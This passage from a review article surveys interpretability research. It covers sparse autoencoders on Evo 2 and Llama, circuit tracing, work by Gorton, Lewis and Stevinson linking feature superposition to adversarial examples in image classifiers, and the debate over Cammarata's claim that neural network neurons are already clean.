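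In February 2025, Goodfire described "early signs of life" in using Evo 2's features to design new protein structures, but said that steering Evo 2 was much more complex than steering a language model.

The Evo 2 paper appeared in *Nature* online on 4 March 2026 and in the April issue. According to the preprint's abstract, Evo 2 "autonomously learns a breadth of biological features". The published version, *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, states instead that the model learns "representations associated with biological features". The newer wording fits the evidence better, since contrastive search finds associations and the researchers did not test most of the matches the way they tested the prophage feature.

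### Detecting known concepts and discovering new ones

The gap between the prophage feature and the trained classifier fits a wider pattern. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, published by Google DeepMind's interpretability team in March 2025, compared SAE features with a linear probe, a single direction fitted to labelled examples, for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The probe was almost perfect, even on types of prompts missing from its training data. A classifier using about 20 SAE features did well on familiar types but noticeably worse on unfamiliar ones.

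Goodfire had trained its Llama SAEs on chat data, and the DeepMind team tested whether such data would help. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap. A probe also did worse on the SAE's reconstructed activations than on the originals, which suggests that relevant information was lost in the reconstruction. The team made SAE research a lower priority.

These results are evidence against using SAEs to detect concepts that researchers can already name and label. They are less relevant when nobody knows what to look for, because a probe needs labelled examples. Peng, Movva and colleagues replied with this argument in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025). They see the negative results and the enthusiasm for SAEs as compatible because the two concern different uses.

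The Evo 2 work only partly supports this defence. The SAE revealed a link between prophages and CRISPR spacers that the researchers had not searched for, but biologists already knew that spacers often come from viruses. The other features in the preprint also match known biology, partly because the researchers checked them against existing annotations. The features show that an SAE can recover real concepts without labels, which is necessary for discovery but is not itself a discovery. Goodfire kept working on detection, and in October 2025 it published a post about using SAE-based probes in production with the company Rakuten to find personal information.

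### Circuit tracing

An SAE describes what one layer represents, but not how the model computes that representation or uses it afterward. In 2025, Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs to trace these steps. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each of its features reads the input to one layer's MLP (a component of the layer) and helps predict the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The researchers then draw a graph for a particular prompt, whose nodes are the input tokens, the active features and the possible next tokens. A line between two nodes shows how much one contributed to the other. "Error nodes" represent whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. After removing the weakest connections, the researchers can follow a path from the prompt to the answer.

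In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind reviewed this method in a joint report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. It lists Gorton as a contributor but not a core contributor. The main finding on replication was that teams outside Anthropic could build attribution graphs for open models and find interpretable mechanisms in them.

Gorton is one of seven people named on Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, which had more mixed results. The team used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, and chose a task that Hanna and colleagues had partly explained in 2023. Given the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", the model should continue with a number above 11. Hanna and colleagues had found neurons that promote later years and suppress earlier ones, with a cutoff that depends on the year in the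 prompt.

Goodfire's transcoder had 589,824 features across 12 layers. The team built a graph for this one prompt, selected the most influential features, and varied the year in the prompt to measure which years each feature promoted. Several features promoted larger numbers. But one of the most influential depended little on the starting year, and could promote 62 even when the war began in 1790. Another affected the answer only when the starting year was 1711, so it was more like an entry in a lookup table than a general rule for comparing numbers.

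The team also found a feature that promoted even numbers after odd ones. In ordinary text, it was active just before the second half of contrasting pairs, such as "pros and cons". Hanna and colleagues had not reported a similar feature. The feature could reflect part of the model's computation that the earlier study missed, or the transcoder could be dividing that computation in a misleading way. Goodfire selected its features using a single prompt, and suggested that combining results from many prompts might remove some of the distracting features and give a cleaner circuit.

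## Superposition as a cause of adversarial examples, and later tests

An adversarial example is an input altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make a neural network make a mistake. For example, a classifier might label an altered photograph of a truck as a car. Researchers have studied these failures for more than a decade but have not agreed on their cause.

The title of Gorton's paper with Owen Lewis is a reply to a well-known 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, in which Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns that really do predict the right label but that a tiny change can disrupt. As part of their evidence, they altered images so that a network misclassified them, labelled the images with the network's incorrect answers, and trained a new network on them. The new network still classified ordinary images correctly,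 so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

Gorton and Lewis look for the cause in how a network stores its features. They suggest that the mislabelled images were useful for training because an attack activates combinations of genuinely useful circuits that interfere with each other. In their account, an attacker changes one feature by slightly changing many others that overlap with it. If feature $i$ overlaps with the target by $\epsilon_i$ and the attacker pushes it by $\delta_i$, the target's reading changes by

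$$\sum_i \delta_i\,\epsilon_i$$

Suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1. An ordinary image might contain three of them at full strength, which adds 0.3 to the target's reading, and the network can cancel this with a bias of −0.3. An attacker who increases all 50 by only 0.1 adds 50 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.5. After the bias, the target's reading is 0.2, even though the image does not contain that feature. The 50 features don't need to have anything in common except their overlap with the target, which would explain why adversarial changes look like noise. The attacker can then repeat this at the next layer.

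How much the overlaps help the attacker depends on how the change to the features is limited. If each feature can move by at most 0.1, the attacker can shift the target by 0.1 directly and by another 0.5 through the overlaps, for a total of 0.6, six times the shift possible without them. If the limit is on the overall length of the change (its L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares), the overlaps add only about 22%, because the attacker has to divide a change of fixed length among 51 features. Gorton and Lewis limited the overall length in their toy experiments.

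### Toy models

Elhage and colleagues had already demonstrated this kind of attack in their 2022 toy models, and Gorton and Lewis extended the work. Their networks compress 100 input features into 20 hidden units and then try to rebuild the input:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T x + b)$$

Such a network does not use superposition when every feature is always present, but as the features become sparser, it represents more of them than it has hidden units. Gorton and Lewis trained 30 models, lowering the probability that a feature is present across them from 1 to 0.1. To attack a model, they added a little noise to an input, found the direction that increased the reconstruction error fastest, and moved the input that way by 10% of the average input norm.

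Models with more superposition were more vulnerable, except that vulnerability dipped when the models switched to antipodal superposition, in which two features share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis do not explain this, but the dip suggests that the arrangement of the features matters as well as their number.

Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs, which makes the models harder to compare. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should work against their result, since an input with fewer active features gives an attacker fewer open paths through the ReLU. A second experiment is a better check because it changes the network but keeps the same range of sparsity levels.

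In this experiment, Gorton and Lewis used adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training examples, and weighted the loss equally between clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, the resulting models were less vulnerable than ordinarily trained ones and represented fewer features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis also compared one robust model with one non-robust model and found that the average interference between features was about twice as high in the non-robust one. They suggest that ordinary training reduces interference on typical inputs, while adversarial training also has to reduce it in the worst case.

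The robust models were often more robust than their level of superposition would predict. Adversarial training therefore seems to do more than reduce the number of features. Gorton and Lewis conjecture that some patterns of overlap are easier to attack than others.

The paper appears to contain a slip in its measure of superposition. It gives the number of features per dimension as

$$\frac{\lVert W \rVert_F^2}{n}$$

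The numerator is the sum of the squared weights, which roughly counts the represented features because each has a length of about 1. The denominator, $n$, is the number of input features in this experiment, 100, so the ratio could hardly exceed 1, yet the paper treats values above 1 as the sign of superposition. The denominator should be the number of hidden units, 20. An earlier part of the paper uses $n$ for the number of dimensions, which may explain the error. Correcting this multiplies every value by five and leaves the trend unchanged.

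### The test on ResNet18

Gorton and Lewis then tested ResNet18, an image classifier. They used versions that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one with no adversarial training and the others trained to resist attacks of different sizes. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so their number and overlaps can't be measured directly. Gorton and Lewis therefore trained SAEs on the networks' activations and used the reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the same number of active entries, the SAEs reconstructed the activations of more robust networks more accurately.

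They reason that a network with more superposition gives the SAE more features to learn and more to reconstruct at once, and that denser overlaps make it easier to mistake one feature for another. They could not think of any change other than reduced superposition that would lower the error.

Correlated activations are one possibility. If two channels always rise and fall together, one dictionary entry can reconstruct both. An SAE would more easily reconstruct the activations of a network if they varied along fewer directions, even if the network's features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis standardised each network's activations, which removes differences in scale but not correlations between channels. They could have checked for these correlations by counting how many directions account for most of the variation in each network's activations.

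They also counted how many SAE features were active for clean and attacked images. These are the averages for the last two stages of the network:

| Stage | Clean images | One-step attack | Multi-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3 | 73 | 75 | 101 |
| Layer 4 | 126 | 128 | 351 |

The large increase for the multi-step attack is what Gorton and Lewis would expect if interference built up from layer to layer. The weaker one-step attack barely changed the count. They compared attacked images only with clean ones, so some of the increase could come from showing the SAE unfamiliar inputs. Images with random noise of the same size would have been a useful control. In September 2025, Gorton and Lewis corrected a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked images.

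The paper also calls its network ResNet18 but gives the widths of its four stages as 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet50. ResNet18 has widths of 64, 128, 256 and 512, and *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) also gives its final width as 512. Either the widths or the name must be wrong. The comparison still works if all the versions had the same architecture, but anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which network to use.

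A larger limitation is that Gorton and Lewis could not change the amount of superposition in a real network. They could show that robust training lowers SAE error, but not that reducing superposition would make ResNet18 harder to fool. They conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples. They also "take seriously the possibility" that it is the primary cause, but do not claim to have shown this. If it is, a network can't be made robust without losing some of the benefit of superposition, which lets it act like a much larger network. The toy models are good evidence that superposition is at least one cause, and the evidence from ResNet18 is suggestive.

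### Controlling superposition with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues controlled superposition in part of a real classifier by putting a narrow layer just before the final output. If this layer has fewer dimensions than there are classes, the directions for some classes have to overlap. They could read these directions from the final weights, so they did not need an SAE to find them.

They first studied a simple task in which the input contains some evidence for each class and the correct answer is the class with the most. The researchers could recalculate the correct answer after an attack, so they could tell when the network was wrong. For this network, they proved that the most effective change for turning class A into class B, given a limit on its overall length, is

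$$\delta \propto W_e^T (w_B - w_A)$$

where $W_e$ holds the weights into the narrow layer and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the directions for the two classes.

For example, a network could represent four classes in two dimensions, with A pointing along (1, 0), B along (0, 1), C along (−1, 0) and D along (0, −1). It could then score A only as the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and B only as the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

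| | A | B | C | D | Score for A | Score for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Attacked input | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The attack changes each piece of evidence by only 0.06. A still has the most evidence, but the network now chooses B. Half of the attack's budget goes to changing the evidence for C and D, which should be irrelevant to a choice between A and B. With four dimensions, the network could score each class separately and would still choose A.

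Stevinson and colleagues used a standard search to find attacks, which closely matched their formula, with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the narrow layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They also tested why an attack on one network often works on another, which Gorton and Lewis had listed among the facts that superposition might explain. Attacks succeeded on a second network 98% of the time when the training data pushed both networks towards the same arrangement of classes, and 5% of the time when the data left the arrangement free.

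The researchers then trained vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier, on several sets of photographs. For each attack, they compared each class's overlap with the direction of the attack to how much the altered pixels raised or lowered that class's score. They left out the original and target classes, which would have inflated the correlation. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the correlation was 0.16 with ten dimensions and 0.89 with two. The two-dimensional bottleneck is an extreme case, since it also reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 89% to 59%. On CIFAR-100, a tighter bottleneck raised the correlation from 0.34 to 0.61 and reduced accuracy by only about four points.

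A bottleneck can also arise without a narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues increased weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, the number of directions needed to explain 95% of the variation in activations fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This is a problem for the proxy in the ResNet18 test, because activations that vary along fewer directions should be easier for an SAE to reconstruct, yet here the attacks followed the interference more closely.

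Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial vulnerability but not necessary. Attacks on the vision transformers still succeeded when there were as many dimensions as classes, although superposition in earlier layers might have contributed to their success. The study therefore strengthens the case that superposition is one cause of adversarial vulnerability. It does not show whether superposition is the main cause, because it does not measure how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

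### Cammarata's challenge

All of this work assumes that real networks use superposition. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, one of the original Circuits researchers and now at Goodfire, questioned that assumption for InceptionV1, the network Gorton studied in their first papers. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues, as a working hypothesis, that superposition was the wrong explanation for the network's polysemantic neurons.

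Cammarata blames weak interpretability tools and flaws in the architecture that overloaded the later layers. He retrained the network with ordinary architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost no neurons in the original last layer had seemed interpretable, but in the new version 99–100% were. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as a single neuron for many kinds of car, instead of neurons that combined unrelated things.

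Cammarata also returned to the evidence that had persuaded many researchers, himself included, that superposition was real. One example was a circuit he and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so the network was not storing the car there. According to 高 (2026), in *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese-language news report, he now thinks the supposed dog neurons detect objects that face the camera and look the same on both sides. He also thinks a famous neuron for cats' faces and the fronts of cars detects a V shape.

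Cammarata attributes most of the remaining cases to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron's meaning gradually extends to related things. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last examples would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

Two of the reported results concern mixed3b, the layer with Gorton's curve detectors. According to 高, Cammarata reduced the layer from 480 neurons to ten and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable, and one detected curves and loops that ten separate neurons had previously detected. He also found that SAE features responded several times more broadly than the original neurons.

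The second result conflicts with Gorton's claim that SAEs can split some polysemantic neurons into features that are closer to having a single meaning. Gorton supported this claim with selected examples, so each finding could be true of different features. The ten-neuron experiment is weaker evidence against Gorton because it shows what a new network learns when it has very little space, not how the original network used its 480 neurons.

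Gorton's measurements of the curve detectors do not depend on who is right. The SAE features responded to orientations that the known neurons missed, and superposition is only one possible explanation for the gaps. The result for the double curve neuron is more open to dispute. Gorton found that the SAE was more likely to separate the neuron's two curves under a stronger sparsity penalty, but the penalty favors separation whenever the curves usually occur apart, even if the network uses them as one concept. Checking whether later neurons respond differently to the two curves would be a better test.

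Cammarata agrees that the original architecture produces messy neurons in its late layers, so Gorton's SAE features and circuit in mixed5b may still usefully describe that network. But if he is right that the architecture is the cause, researchers may have less need for SAEs in better-designed networks.

This challenge doesn't affect the toy experiments on adversarial examples, because those networks have to use superposition to represent more than 20 features. The claim about real networks is less certain. Attacking Cammarata's retrained networks would be a good test. If superposition made the original InceptionV1 messy and is also the main cause of adversarial examples, the cleaner retrained networks should be much harder to fool. If they are just as easy to fool, either superposition is not the main cause or a network can have readable neurons and still use superposition.

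### The dispute over language models

Cammarata makes a similar argument about language models. On 10 November 2026, Goodfire published a more technical companion to the essay, and its authors include Tom McGrath and Gorton's co-author Owen Lewis. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the MLP neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many groups of neurons, called experts.

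Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, and the model's prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one role, or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote descriptions of the neurons, and another model used these to distinguish passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. They still describe some neurons as "genuinely polysemantic".

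Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support the focus on neurons. They looked at what a neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the name "John" in two largely unrelated contexts, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. Both researchers list their affiliation as Anthropic, where Gorton was working by June, and Shone did the work in a fellowship programme there. Neither their post nor the critical replies carry Gorton's name.

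Other researchers were less convinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, according to Newsroom America (2026), which summarised reporting by MIT Technology Review. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture. Cammarata acknowledged that some people had taken his claims too far, and that it remains unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

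*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) was the most detailed reply about the number of neurons a model needs. It pointed out that Goodfire's sparsity figures came from one model and left out an expert that is always active. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons, not 7.8%. inneratom-ai also tested 23 models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000, which is a lot to follow for one token even if every neuron has a clear meaning.

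testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asked which texts Goodfire had used, since an explanation that works on ordinary text may fail on unfamiliar text. The post suggested testing nonsense, new patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, and attempts to get around its safeguards. This objection is especially relevant to adversarial examples. Gorton and Lewis's argument is that interference stays small on ordinary inputs and becomes large when an attacker chooses the input, so a neuron could look clean in normal use and still be vulnerable.

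Lewis's two papers may also conflict less than they seem to. Tigges and colleagues studied neurons inside MLPs, while the SAEs in the ResNet18 test were trained on the outputs of residual stages. Each block in a residual network adds its result to a running total, called the residual stream in a transformer. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in that stream but not in the MLP neurons, partly because compression is much more necessary in the stream. She also argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference. If the same is true of image classifiers, a network could have readable neurons and still be vulnerable to the attacks that Gorton and Lewis describe.
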